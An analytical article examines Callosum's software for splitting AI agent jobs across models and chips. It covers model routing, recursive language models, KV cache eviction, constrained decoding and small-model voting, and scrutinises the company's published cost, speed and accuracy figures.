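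A block need not contain a model. *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence* (2026), a company profile on AI Engineer's conference website, describes Callosum's blocks as reusable combinations of model calls and deterministic operations. A deterministic operation is ordinary code that always gives the same output for the same input, such as code that picks the lowest of five prices. A language model can make that choice too, but it costs more and occasionally gets it wrong. Part of any saving may therefore come from removing models from steps that don't need them, which a customer could do without a mixture of chips.

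Reuse matters because splitting a job well takes effort. Round Treasury, one of Callosum's customers, uses the software to extract data from invoices and receipts. Every document goes through much the same steps, so engineers can divide the work once and run the result thousands of times. The kettle task is harder to prepare for because nobody can list all its steps in advance. The cookie banner and the sold-out colour only turn up once the assistant is on the page, and the software then has to choose a model for a new step mid-job.

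Finally, the software has to combine the results. In the kettle task, ordinary code could add each price to its delivery charge and sort the totals, and a large model would check the list only if the offers differed in some other way, such as a three-week wait for delivery. This works as long as each block returns its result in the agreed form. If a small model returns "from £29" where the next block needs a number, the sum fails or, worse, the code treats £29 as the exact price and produces a total that may be too low.

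### How the software picks a model

According to DCVC, the software can send each task to the "cheapest available model on the cheapest available hardware", within limits that the customer sets. Taken literally, that rule would favour the worst model on offer, so one of the limits has to be a minimum quality. The rule then looks something like this:

choose the model and chip with the lowest cost for the step, provided that
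expected quality ≥ the level required, and
expected time ≤ the time allowed.

Callosum can measure in advance what a model costs to run on a given chip and roughly how fast it runs there. Quality is harder to predict because it depends on the step of the job. A small model may read prices correctly from four shops' pages and fail on the fifth, and nobody knows that before trying it.

Most of what is known about how Callosum predicts quality comes from *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence* (Bertagnoli, 2026), a conference talk by one of the company's founding engineers. An audience member asked whether engineers had fixed in advance which steps go to the cheaper model, or whether a smarter model decided. Adrian Bertagnoli replied that the team had started with "bespoke decisions" that assigned certain simple subtasks to simple models, but had since built an automation layer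 that detects a task's complexity and predicts which model and hardware suit it best.

He didn't say what kind of predictor this is, what data it learned from or how often it is right. AI Engineer adds only that the system learns to route work within limits on cost, energy and speed. It is fairly clear that Callosum has an automatic chooser, but no published evidence shows how good it is.

Handwritten rules are easy to check, and they suit a job like invoice processing, where the same few kinds of step recur. But they need rewriting whenever a better small model appears, and they don't cover steps that no engineer foresaw. A predictor can handle both problems, but it can also send a step to the wrong model. The customer overpays by a few cents if an easy step goes to the large model, but if a hard step goes to the small one, the answer may be wrong and every later step may build on it. The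 second mistake is usually worse, so a cautious predictor will choose the large model when a step's difficulty is unclear, which gives up some of the saving.

Another approach is to try the small model first. The chipmaker Cerebras recommends this in *Getting the most out of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna*, a guide to three OpenAI models. Luna is the fastest of the three and Sol the most capable. The guide notes that users have to choose a model before it has generated any tokens, and suggests starting most tasks with Luna and moving up when progress stalls. This approach needs no predictor, but it needs a way to detect failure. That is often easy in programming, because the code doesn't run, but harder with prices, because a wrong price looks just like a right one. In his answer, Bertagnoli described prediction and didn't mention whether the software also moves failed steps up to a larger model.

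### Reading a long text in pieces

Bertagnoli's talk covered two methods in more detail. The first, which he calls heterogeneous recursion, deals with texts that are too long for a model to handle well. It builds on *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

Every model has a context window, the most text it can take in at once, which for GPT-5 is 272,000 tokens. Answers can get worse well before the text reaches that limit, a problem known as context rot, and how quickly this happens depends on the task. Finding one phrase requires the same small piece of information however long the document is. Counting the complaints in a log requires nearly every line, so the work grows in proportion to the length. Comparing every pair of entries takes work that grows with the square of the length, so doubling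 a log from 1,000 entries to 2,000 raises the number of pairs from 499,500 to almost 2 million. Bertagnoli said that models can do the search task across the whole window but get worse at the other two once the text fills somewhere between 30% and 60% of it.

A recursive language model avoids the problem by keeping the text out of the prompt. Suppose a company wants to know the most common reason for refund requests in a customer support log of 2 million tokens, seven times what GPT-5 can take in. The method works like this:

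1. The software stores the log as a variable in a Python session, where a model can run code and look at the output. The main model, called the root, receives only a few facts about the log, such as its length and its first lines.
2. The root writes code that prints a few records to see how they are laid out, and then picks out those that mention refunds.
3. The same code groups these records into batches and passes each batch to a separate model call, with the question of what reason each customer gave.
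4. The answers go into new variables. Code counts the reasons, and the root returns the most common one.

If the log holds 10,000 records of 200 tokens each and 600 of them mention refunds, sending those 600 in batches of 20 takes 30 calls of about 4,000 tokens each. Together, the calls process 120,000 tokens, 6% of the log, and each is far below the limit of its context window. (The figures are invented, but the written version of Bertagnoli's talk uses a similar log.) The second step is the weak point, because a search for "refund" misses the customer who wrote "I want my money back", and later calls can't correct the mistake because they never receive that record.

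Zhang and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar kind of agent, which takes the whole text into its window and writes out each subtask for its helpers. That agent can delegate only a handful of tasks because it has to produce every request token by token. A root can launch 30 or 30,000 calls by writing a loop of two or three lines. It also sees only a short extract of whatever its code prints, so its window fills slowly. The final answer can be stored in a variable, so it too can be longer than the window.

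In their GPT-5 experiments, the MIT researchers used GPT-5 as the root model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the calls it launched, to balance ability against cost. According to Bertagnoli, Callosum's software chooses a model and a chip for each extract, whereas the MIT system used one fixed model for all of them. He showed versions running on chips from Cerebras and SambaNova.

Cheaper calls are worth looking for because recursion can improve the answers without saving money. On one of the MIT tests, in which nearly every line mattered, the recursive system cost an average of $0.43 per task, compared with $0.14 for GPT-5 alone.

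The calls are easy to hand to other models because each one is self-contained. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how this works in a slightly different design, in which the model itself writes special markers to open and close a call. When it opens a call, the software pauses the current text and starts a new one that contains only the question. When the call ends, the software discards the working and adds only the answer to the original text. Calls can open further calls, and the most recently opened one finishes first.

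A different model on a different chip could fill any of those places, provided that it can answer the question. It receives only that question, so if the root counts exchanges as refunds without stating this in the question, the smaller model can't check the original request.

### Leaving the zooming to a small model

The second method is for assistants that use websites. Such an assistant usually works from a screenshot, so it needs a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text. It has to plan what to do next and look closely at the page, and Callosum gives these two tasks to different models. In the combinations that Bertagnoli presented, a large model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, works with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open-weight vision-language model with only 8 billion parameters.

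For example, a shop's page might show a kettle's price in small print, between a crossed-out old price and a monthly instalment. The large model determines that the task requires the current price and that the screenshot is too coarse to read. The small model then zooms in on that part of the page and checks it, and the large model uses the result to plan the next click. "You don't need GPT to zoom for you," Bertagnoli said. Callosum's engineers initially assigned these and other steps by hand.

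He did not say how much of the work on the image the small model does. Ordinary code can crop and enlarge an image once it has the coordinates, so a model is useful only for finding the right place or reading what is there. If the small model only finds the place, the large one still has to read the price. Having the small model read the price too saves more, but if it reports the instalment as the full price, the large model is unlikely to check the image again.

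The saving can also build up over the job, because models process images as tokens and a simple loop carries them into every later call. If each of 20 steps adds a close-up worth 1,000 tokens to the large model's input, the later calls have to carry

1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 190,000 extra tokens.

If the small model handles the close-ups and returns 20 tokens of text each time, the figure drops to 3,800. A system that reuses its KV cache would save less.

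### Why chips suit different phases

In the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model, memory speed limited decode to 50 tokens a second for a single user. Arithmetic speed limits prefill, and that limit is far higher.

Suppose the model stores each parameter in one byte, so that it has 70 billion of them. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or 140 billion in all. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second could then process

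1,000 trillion ÷ 140 billion ≈ 7,100 tokens a second.

During prefill, the chip can get reasonably close to this. During decode for one user, it uses less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity. The operator would need to serve about 140 users at once to use the chip's full capacity, even before counting the time to read their KV caches.

Whether faster memory is worth paying for therefore depends on the step. The table compares two steps on this chip and on a chip with the same arithmetic speed but ten times the memory speed.

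| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Prefill | Decode | Total with faster memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a price from a long page | 20,000 | 10 | 2.8 s | 0.2 s | 2.8 s |
| Write a plan | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.3 s | 20 s | 2.3 s |

The faster memory makes almost no difference to the first step but speeds up the second nearly nine times, so a customer who ran both on the more expensive chip would waste money on the first step.

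SemiWiki, a chip industry website, describes GPUs as the most efficient choice for prefill because they can do a lot of arithmetic in parallel. Cerebras, by contrast, has gone furthest in shortening the distance that parameters travel. It makes each accelerator from a whole silicon wafer and puts the memory on the wafer beside the computing cores. On the same day as the funding round, Cerebras (2026) announced a partnership that lets Callosum's customers use these chips through Callosum's interfaces. According to SiliconANGLE, Tailored Inference supported accelerators from more than half a dozen companies at launch.

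Speed can vary widely among real services. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please* found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran at around 40 tokens a second in normal use. Cerebras advertises GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens a second, up to ten times faster than Sol's regular mode. To match that, the 70-gigabyte model would need a memory speed of 52,500 gigabytes a second, 15 times that of the chip in the example. The comparison is rough, because operators spread large models over several chips and many models use only some of their parameters for each token.

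An operator can even split a single call, running prefill on one chip and decode on another. Cerebras told SiliconANGLE that its newest system is particularly good at decode and can work alongside chips from AMD and Amazon that handle prefill. Callosum's software runs on both companies' chips, so it could use such a pairing. But SiliconANGLE describes Tailored Inference as choosing a chip for each model, a simpler decision than choosing one for each phase.

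Dividing a call between two chips requires the first to send the KV cache to the second, which is slow if they are in different data centres. This helps explain a project Bertagnoli mentioned, a British cluster with different kinds of chip on one site. He said ARIA had given Callosum a grant of "3 million", presumably pounds, for it. According to the written version of his talk, Callosum's funding announcement describes research and development for a cluster but doesn't establish that one is running.

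Callosum also can't choose the chip for every model. Anyone can load an open-weight model such as Llama 70B onto a Cerebras machine, which is one of DCVC's examples of what the software might do. DCVC's other example, "ChatGPT 5" on an Nvidia chip rented from Amazon, is harder to take literally. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's parameters, so customers have to use the model wherever OpenAI or its partners run it. Callosum therefore has a much wider choice of hardware for open-weight models than for closed ones, where it can decide whether to use the model and sometimes which supplier to buy from.

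### What the job costs afterwards

If each of the 20 calls in the earlier five-shop example costs $0.04 on the large model (these prices are also invented), the total is 20 × $0.04 = $0.80.

Now suppose that 14 of the calls are easy: the five searches, the five clicks to open a product page, and the price at four of the shops. A small model does each of these for $0.001. The large model keeps the five delivery charges, which may depend on the small print, and the price at the fifth shop, where the page lists several sizes of kettle. The job now costs

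6 × $0.04 + 14 × $0.001 = $0.254,

or about $0.25. If the small model fails on a tenth of its 14 steps and the large model has to redo them, that adds 1.4 × $0.04 = $0.056 on average and brings the cost to about $0.31. The customer still saves 61%.

Each step that moved became 40 times cheaper, but the whole job became only about three times cheaper. The six steps that stayed behind cost $0.24 on their own, so the bill couldn't fall below that even if the small model were free. Computer scientists know the same pattern from Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program speeds up when only part of it gets faster. For costs it reads

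overall factor = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s),

where f is the share of the original cost that moves and s is how many times cheaper that share becomes. Here f is 0.7 and s is 40, which gives 3.15. A small model that was 1,000 times cheaper would raise the factor only to 3.3. It would help far more to find four more steps that the small model could do: with f at 0.9 and s still at 40, the job becomes eight times cheaper. Callosum therefore gains more from a chooser that can safely move more steps than from ever-cheaper small models.

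The formula also helps check the company's own figures for web navigation. Bertagnoli said that zooming and similar subtasks became 43 times cheaper and 11 times faster, and that the whole job, with GPT-5.2 as the large model, became 3.7 times cheaper and three times faster. If all the savings came from those subtasks, they must have made up about 75% of the original cost and 73% of the original time. The two shares are close, so the figures are at least consistent with each other, but three-quarters is a large share for subtasks like zooming. Perhaps the test involved an unusual amount of close looking, the small model does much more than prepare the view, or some of the savings came from elsewhere.

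On price alone, trying the small model first is almost always worthwhile. An attempt costs a fortieth as much as a call to the large model, so trying it first saves money if the small model succeeds more than once in 40 attempts. But the $0.31 figure excludes Callosum's fee and the cost of running the chooser, and it is correct only if the software detects every failure at no cost. If the large model has to check all 14 results at $0.01 each, the cost rises to about $0.45 and the saving falls to 44%.

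Without checks, the job stays cheap but unreliable. If each of the 14 steps has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.9¹⁴, or 23%. Even at 99% per step, about one job in eight contains a mistake. Some mistakes, such as a click that misses its button, are harmless because they show up in the next screenshot, but a misread price goes straight into the comparison. That might cost someone buying a kettle a few pounds, but Achterberg's own example of this kind of work was automating payments, where a customer would probably want to pay for the checks.

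## How can reused work and tool calls be made cheaper?

Sending easy steps to a small model lowers the price of those calls, but each call can still waste processor time. An accelerator may process the same instructions repeatedly, or stand idle while another processor checks the format of an answer. Callosum advertises that it optimises "models and hardware together", and a technical post by the company describes a method for each problem. Callosum's home page doesn't mention either method when it describes Tailored Inference, so customers may not have them yet.

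### Choosing what to discard

The KV cache saves a model from processing the same text twice, but an accelerator can hold only a limited amount of it. When the memory is full, most serving software (the programs that run models and answer requests) discards the data that has gone unused longest, a rule called "least recently used" (LRU). This suits chatbots because a user who wrote a minute ago is more likely to write again than one who left an hour ago.

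LRU performs badly when calls repeat in a loop. Suppose a company processes each invoice in six calls, A to F, and each call starts with its own long instructions. The accelerator can cache the instructions for only five of them. In 1966 László Bélády, a computer scientist at IBM, described the best possible rule for such a case, which is to discard the item whose next use is furthest in the future. On the first invoice, LRU and Bélády's rule both fill the cache with A to E. The table shows what happens next.

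| Call | Cache under LRU | Cache under Bélády's rule |
|---|---|---|
| First invoice, F | Miss, drops A: B C D E F | Miss, drops E: A B C D F |
| Second invoice, A | Miss, drops B: C D E F A | Hit: A B C D F |
| B | Miss, drops C: D E F A B | Hit: A B C D F |
| C | Miss, drops D: E F A B C | Hit: A B C D F |
| D | Miss, drops E: F A B C D | Hit: A B C D F |
| E | Miss, drops F: A B C D E | Miss, drops D: A B C E F |
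| F | Miss, drops A: B C D E F | Hit: A B C E F |

LRU always discards exactly the instructions that the next call needs, so it misses all six on the second invoice and on every later one. Bélády's rule misses only E on the second invoice, D on the third, C on the fourth and B on the fifth. On the sixth it misses both A and F, and then the pattern repeats. That makes six misses in five passes, or 1.2 per pass. With n calls and room for k of them, the long-run average is

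misses per pass = n × (n − k) ÷ (n − 1).

If the accelerator had room for all six, neither rule would cause any misses after the first invoice, so the better rule helps only when memory is short.

The time saved depends on how much the model writes. Suppose each set of instructions is 5,000 tokens long and the chip, as in the earlier example, reads about 7,100 tokens a second and writes 50. With LRU, the chip rereads 30,000 tokens per invoice, which takes 4.2 seconds. Bélády's rule cuts that to 0.8 seconds on average. If each call writes only 10 tokens, the writing takes 1.2 seconds per invoice and the whole job becomes about 2.7 times faster. If each call writes 500, the writing takes a minute and the job speeds up by only 6%.

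Callosum's results follow the same pattern. Its post reports a speedup of up to 2.4 times when most of the work is processing input, but only 20% on a podcast task. The 20% figure is probably a better guide for customers whose jobs generate a fair amount of text.

### KVFlow did it first

Pan, Patel and colleagues (2025) deserve credit for applying this idea to AI agents in *KVFlow*, a paper from the University of California San Diego and Amazon's cloud division. It came out in July 2025, a month before Callosum Technologies was registered. Its rule is a practical version of Bélády's, though the paper doesn't cite him.

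KVFlow represents a job as a graph of agents, where each agent is a call with its own fixed instructions. It counts how many steps remain before each agent could next run. An agent's number is one more than the larger of two earlier agents' numbers if it has to wait for both, or one more than the smaller if either can trigger it. When memory runs short, KVFlow first discards text specific to one request, then the instructions with the highest numbers. If several agents share the same opening text, that text gets the lowest of their numbers, so it is kept while any of them is due to run soon. KVFlow also keeps copies of discarded instructions in the computer's main memory and loads them back while an earlier agent is still running.

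Pan and colleagues built this into SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, and tested it on a chain of ten agents with random text as input. With 8,192 tokens of fixed instructions per agent and 32 tokens of output, the job ran 2.91 times faster than on SGLang using only the accelerator's memory, and 1.83 times faster than on a version of SGLang that also kept copies in main memory. The advantage shrank as the output grew.

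KVFlow's largest speedup over that second baseline, 2.19 times, comes from running many jobs at once. In one such test, keeping copies in main memory had slowed SGLang to 0.57 times its ordinary speed. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1.25, which is also the largest speedup the paper reports over ordinary SGLang with many jobs running. Much of the 2.19 therefore seems to come from a weak baseline. In a more realistic test, four agents answered financial questions using instructions of a few dozen to several hundred tokens, and KVFlow was at most 1.12 times as fast as ordinary SGLang.

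### Why the steps have to be predictable

Bélády's rule requires information about future use, which a server rarely has. Invoice processing is almost predictable enough for the rule, because F always follows E, but the kettle task has no fixed order.

KVFlow handles known branches by preparing for every agent that might run next, up to a limit, but it can't prepare for a step missing from its graph. *Leyline* (Ma, Eitzinger and Koestler, 2026) describes how agents retry failed tool calls, drop outdated results and change course. These edits can also move text to a new position. An ordinary cache can't reuse the moved text, because everything from the first token onwards has to match. Timing is uncertain too. *Continuum* (Li, Mang and colleagues, 2025) notes that every tool call pauses the model, and that the server may discard the agent's cache during the pause. Its system keeps the cache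 in memory for a limited period, called a time-to-live.

A wrong forecast doesn't harm the answer, unlike sending a hard step to a weak model. If the software discards instructions that are needed again, the accelerator reprocesses them and the customer waits a little longer.

Callosum's mixed systems also limit the method. One model can't use another's KV cache, so when a job is split among several models, each can reuse only the text it has processed itself. And Callosum can't use the method on closed models that it buys through OpenAI's or another supplier's API, because the supplier controls the cache.

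### What open-source software already does

LRU is still the default in SGLang, according to its current documentation, *Radix Cache Eviction Policies*. The alternatives rank text by how often requests have reused it, by a priority attached to the request, or by how long the next reply would otherwise take to start. The last option comes from *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025), which shows that LRU can perform arbitrarily badly on the slowest replies. None of the options discards the text that a job will need last.

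The priority setting can get close, though. If an engineer gives A to D a high priority and E and F a low one, E and F keep replacing each other while the other four stay in place. This causes two misses per invoice, compared with six under LRU and 1.2 under Bélády's rule. For a simple fixed loop, a customer could get most of the benefit without Callosum.

SGLang can now also favour cached text from sessions that are still active, as LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* explained in August 2026. On software-engineering tasks, the first token arrived 2.9% to 16.6% sooner than with LRU, but the test also changed the cache's design, so the new rule may not account for all of the improvement. The rule also doesn't use the order of the steps. If all six calls belonged to equally active sessions, they would tie, and SGLang would fall back on LRU.

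Nvidia's open-source program Dynamo is moving in the same direction. In *Session-Aware Agentic Inference with NVIDIA Dynamo* (October 2026), Dhanani, Li and Chung wrote that most open-source serving software still handled each request separately. Dynamo attaches an identifier to every call in a session and recognises the identifiers that popular coding agents already send. A proposed addition would let it give SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, hints about what to keep.

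Operators can avoid much of the problem by moving the cache to cheaper memory instead of discarding it. SemiAnalysis' *LMCache* describes an open-source layer that does this for vLLM, using main memory, local disks and remote storage. Singh (2026) reports in *Benchmarking tiered KV cache offloading on H100 GPUs in OpenShift AI 3.5* that a similar feature in Red Hat's software raised throughput 5.8 times and cut the wait for the first token from 60 seconds to 10. Red Hat was testing its own product on long inputs, but the gain is larger than any that KVFlow or Callosum reported from a better rule for what to discard.

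Coding agents leave even less to save. Each call mostly repeats the one before, so the cache already supplies more than 95% of the input in *AgentX*, an open benchmark for such agents (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026). Some of the rest is new text that no cache could contain. Callosum's method is therefore most useful for jobs that cycle through several long sets of instructions on a server short of memory.

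### Forcing a valid answer

Callosum's other method concerns tool calls, the instructions a model writes for ordinary software to carry out. That software accepts only an exact format, so a missing bracket can make the whole call fail and force the model to try again. Structured output prevents this by restricting the model to text that fits the format.

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a score and then picking one of the likelier tokens. Structured output adds a step before the pick, in which the software rules out every token that would break the format. To know which tokens those are, it uses a finite state machine, a list of situations with the characters allowed in each. For a price with two decimal places, the machine looks like this:

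| State | Written so far | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A digit |
| 1 | 29 | A digit or a decimal point |
| 2 | 29. | A digit |
| 3 | 29.9 | A digit |
| 4 | 29.99 | Only the end of the answer |

At state 0, the token "from" is invalid, so the model can't write "from £29", the answer that made the sum fail in the kettle example. The token "29" is valid and leads to state 1. From there, ".99" leads straight to state 4, because one token can cover several characters.

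Checking tokens this way is slow if the software does it afresh each time. A vocabulary may hold more than 50,000 tokens, and checking them all character by character takes millions of operations for every token written, according to the explainer *Constrained Decoding*. In *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, Willard and Louf avoided this by building an index in advance that lists the valid tokens for each state, so the software only has to look up the current state. They extended the approach to grammars, which can describe brackets nested to any depth.

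### Moving the check onto the chip

Even with an index, the check usually runs on the computer's main processor, while the model runs on the accelerator. For every new token, the main processor has to look up the current state of each request, collect the list of valid tokens and send the list to the accelerator. The work grows with the batch size because each request is at a different point in its answer. With 64 requests and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that comes to about 8.2 million yes-or-no entries per step. If the accelerator has to wait for these entries, every request in the batch is delayed.

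Callosum moved the check onto the accelerator, Amazon's Inferentia2 chip. According to Zyphra, an AI company, each of the chip's two cores combines a unit for large matrix calculations with programmable processors for custom operations. Callosum reports that at a batch size of 64, the check took 1.7 microseconds on the chip, compared with roughly 3,000 on the main processor, which made the check itself nearly 1,800 times faster.

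Customers would notice far less, because the old check took up at most 23% of a decode step, the time needed to write one token for every request in the batch. Removing it completely would make decode at most

1 ÷ (1 − 0.23) = 1.30 times faster.

If decode and prefill each take half of a job's total time, the whole job becomes only 1.13 times faster. The method also doesn't reduce the time spent waiting for websites and databases during tool use.

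Good software on the main processor might remove most of the delay anyway. After the model chooses a token, the main processor can prepare the list of valid next tokens while the accelerator spends several milliseconds calculating their scores. If the 23% refers to the batch of 64, a full step took about 13 milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time for a 3-millisecond check. XGrammar, an open-source library included in SGLang, was designed to overlap the two tasks. Structured output is already a standard feature, and Callosum's contribution is a faster way to run it on one chip.

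### Correct format, wrong price

An answer can match the required format and still be false. If a page offers a kettle "from £29" and the size in question costs £35, the format requires a number, but the model can still write 29.00.

Forcing the format can even introduce mistakes, a problem that *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, by researchers at three Californian universities, tries to correct. Suppose a page offers a kettle for £29 or in 12 monthly payments, and the format requires the price as a whole number. The model has a 40% chance of writing "29" and stopping, and a 60% chance of starting with "12", usually because it is about to write "12 payments". If it would stop after "12" only one time in 20, it would answer just "12" in 0.6 × 0.05 = 3% of cases. Of the answers that naturally fit the format, 93% should therefore be 29. But the software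 checks one token at a time, so it allows "12", blocks "payments" and leaves 12 as the price in 60% of cases.

### Eight votes from a small model

To improve the content, Callosum had a 1-billion-parameter model write eight candidate answers and chose among them by vote. This method scored 42% and was about 1.5 times faster than a single answer from an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 41%.

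Eight answers from the small model take roughly as much arithmetic as one from the large model, but they are faster because the chip can generate them as a batch, reading 1 billion parameters from memory at each decoding step instead of 8 billion. This advantage shrinks on a busy server, where large batches already keep the chip's arithmetic units occupied. Structured output makes the vote easier to count, because answers in the same format are easy to compare.

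The one-point lead is too small to show that the group is better. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance could easily produce a two-point gap. The fairer reading is that the small model matched one eight times its size, though both were wrong more than half the time. Voting works when a model's wrong answers differ from one another and its correct ones agree. If six of the eight candidate answers give the monthly instalment instead of the full price, the vote will pick the instalment.

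Serving programs such as vLLM can already produce several answers to one request, and counting them takes a few lines of code, so customers could try this without Callosum. They could also have an assistant pay for a large model only when the vote on a price is split. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* describes a similar method, in which a group of small models passes a question to larger ones when its members disagree. The extra models cost money, but the paper finds that the difference in size between small and large models can easily offset that cost.

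## What do the tests show about cost, speed and accuracy?

Callosum has published tests of three complete tasks: answering questions about a long text, writing reports for a customer, Coworker AI, and shopping on a website. In February and August 2026 it also announced gains on more complex work, without describing the tests. Each time, it reported that its mixed system cost less than a single large model. Much of that saving seems to come from using a cheaper model, which customers can do without Callosum.

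| Job | Baseline | Measure | Callosum's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about long texts (OOLONG) | GPT-5 or GPT-5.2 | Cost and time | 12 times cheaper and 3 times faster, or 7 times cheaper and 5 times faster |
| Reports on GitHub activity (Coworker AI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Cost and quality | 2.1 times cheaper at 30,000 tokens and 1.8 times at 200,000, with quality about 13 points higher |
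| Online shopping (VisualWebArena) | Two earlier web agents | Tasks completed | 66%, against 56% and 53% |
| Online shopping (VisualWebArena) | GPT-5.2 without a helper | Cost per task | $0.22, against $0.83 |

### Two records in one headline

The OOLONG benchmark tests whether a model can take account of a whole text. Zhang and colleagues tested their recursive system on a version with 50 tasks, each with about 131,000 tokens of text. The text is a long list of questions, which the model must sort into categories to work out, for example, whether more of them are about people or places. *Oolong* (2025), the paper on the benchmark, reports that GPT-5 scored 86 out of 100 on texts of 8,000 tokens and 46 on texts of 128,000.

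Callosum kept GPT-5 in charge of the work and sent the extracts to cheaper models on other chips. It advertises the result as "12x cheaper, 5.5x faster", but no single system achieved both. AI Engineer's *Scaling Intelligence Across Models, Workflows, and Chips* (2026), the written version of Bertagnoli's talk, gives figures for each system. The version on SambaNova's chips was 12 times cheaper than the baseline and three times faster, while the version on Cerebras' chips was seven times cheaper and about five times faster.

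DCVC gives yet another account of the Cerebras result, writing that Llama 70B matched the accuracy of "ChatGPT 5" at five times the speed and a fifth of the cost. It leaves out that GPT-5 directed the work in the test while Llama read the extracts. Replacing GPT-5 with Llama altogether would probably produce worse answers.

If Callosum used the same 50 tasks, the claim of "the same accuracy" is also imprecise. A system that gets about half of 50 tasks right has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way, so one system could be noticeably worse than the other without the difference showing up in the test.

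It is unclear which model Callosum had to match. In his talk, Bertagnoli named GPT-5 and then GPT-5.2, the newer model. *Oolong* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 23 out of 100 on OOLONG with texts of 128,000 tokens, half of GPT-5's score. The gap is probably due to a difference in settings. *M-GATE* (2026), a comparison of 53 models, lists GPT-5 as reasoning by default before it answers and GPT-5.2 as a base configuration. If Callosum's baseline was GPT-5.2 without extra reasoning, it was fairly easy to match.

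### Was the baseline too expensive?

Callosum puts the baseline's cost at about $3.20 per task, and Bertagnoli said $3.75. Both figures are far above what Zhang and colleagues paid. In their tests, plain GPT-5 scored 44 at $0.14 per task, and their recursive system with GPT-5-mini scored 56 at $0.43.

One call to GPT-5 could hardly cost $3.20. M-GATE lists GPT-5's price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so filling the 272,000-token window costs $0.34. The model would have to write 286,000 tokens to reach $3.20. Callosum's baseline was therefore probably a recursive system too, with an expensive model reading all the extracts.

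A twelfth of $3.20 is about $0.27. If the tasks were the same length, that would be 1.6 times cheaper than the MIT system, a much smaller saving than 12 times, and still nearly twice the price of plain GPT-5. The Cerebras version, at a seventh of $3.20, would cost about $0.46, slightly more than the MIT system.

But Callosum may have used longer texts. If cost grows in proportion to length, the MIT system would cost $3.20 on a text of about a million tokens, a length at which Zhang and colleagues ran some tests. In that case, the 12-fold saving could be real even against a well-designed recursive system. To settle this, Callosum would need to publish the length of its texts and the cost of a version with GPT-5-mini.

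Average costs in such tests are also imprecise. Across the 50 tasks, the MIT system's cost had a standard deviation of $0.85, twice its average, so a few tasks cost several times as much as the rest. Running the test again could easily change the average by 10 or 20 cents.

### Coworker AI's reports

The Coworker AI test is the only published one that involves a named customer's own work. Coworker AI makes AI agents for offices, and the task was to write reports from activity on GitHub, the website where programmers store and discuss code. Callosum's system cost 52% less than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on inputs of 30,000 tokens and 44% less on inputs of 200,000. Its quality score was about 13 points higher.

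These are the smallest savings in the three tests, and probably the best guide to what a business would save. They shrink as the input grows, perhaps because an expensive model has to do a larger share of the work on long inputs.

Opus 4.5 was easy to undercut on price. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 and $14. Coworker AI could have made each token 1.8 to 2.9 times cheaper by using GPT-5.2 for everything, which would have saved about as much as the mixed system did, or more. The mixed system's real advantage might then be its 13-point gain in quality, but that result is harder to interpret because a report has no single right answer, and its score depends on who or what marks it and which faults they penalise.

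### Two-thirds of the shopping

VisualWebArena is closer to the kettle example. It gives a web agent a task on a realistic mock website, such as finding the cheapest blue kayak, and many of the tasks require the agent to interpret pictures. A program then checks whether the agent completed the task and gives no partial credit. The benchmark has 910 tasks across three sites. Callosum used the shopping site, which has 466 of them.

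Callosum's system completed 66% of the shopping tasks. The two best earlier systems in its comparison completed 56% and 53%, and people completed 88%. The company advertised a gain of 25%, which is the increase from 53% to 66%. The gain over the better of the two earlier systems is 18%, or ten percentage points. If Callosum ran all 466 tasks, a lead of that size is unlikely to be due to luck. If it ran only 100, that conclusion would be much less certain.

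The human score comes from seven college students, who completed 88.7% of the 230 tasks they tried across all three sites, according to *VisualWebArena* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark. In many of the shopping tasks, they didn't look through every page to find the cheapest or best-reviewed product. A good agent could check every page, so it could eventually beat their score.

The system that scored 53% was WALT, from the software company Salesforce. In *WALT*, Prabhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) paired GPT-5, which planned, with GPT-5-mini, which clicked and typed. WALT also studies each website in advance and turns functions such as search and sorting into tools that the agent can call in one step. The comparison is therefore between two mixtures of models. WALT's mixture has older models and a different design, and any of those differences could explain the gain.

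In his talk, Bertagnoli described the two gains as 18% over GPT-5.2 and 25% over Gemini 2.5, a Google model. Callosum's post gives 25% over GPT-5.2 and 18% over Gemini 2.5. The post is more plausible because WALT, the system with the larger gap, ran on an OpenAI model. Both comparisons were with complete agents that had their own tools, and a bare model would probably have scored differently.

Whether a success rate ten points higher is worth paying for depends on what each failure costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person earning $30 an hour takes two minutes to correct each failed purchase, so each failure costs $1. Raising the success rate from 56% to 66% would then save an average of 10 cents a task, about twice what the cheapest model in Callosum's test cost to run. For work like this, accuracy can matter more than the price of tokens.

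### Kimi was already cheap

Callosum also measured what happened when Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the small vision-language model, took over zooming and similar steps from a larger model.

| Main model | Cost per task alone | Cost with the small helper | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $0.83 | $0.22 | 3 times faster |
| Kimi K2.5 | about $0.05 | about $0.05 | 1.3 times faster |

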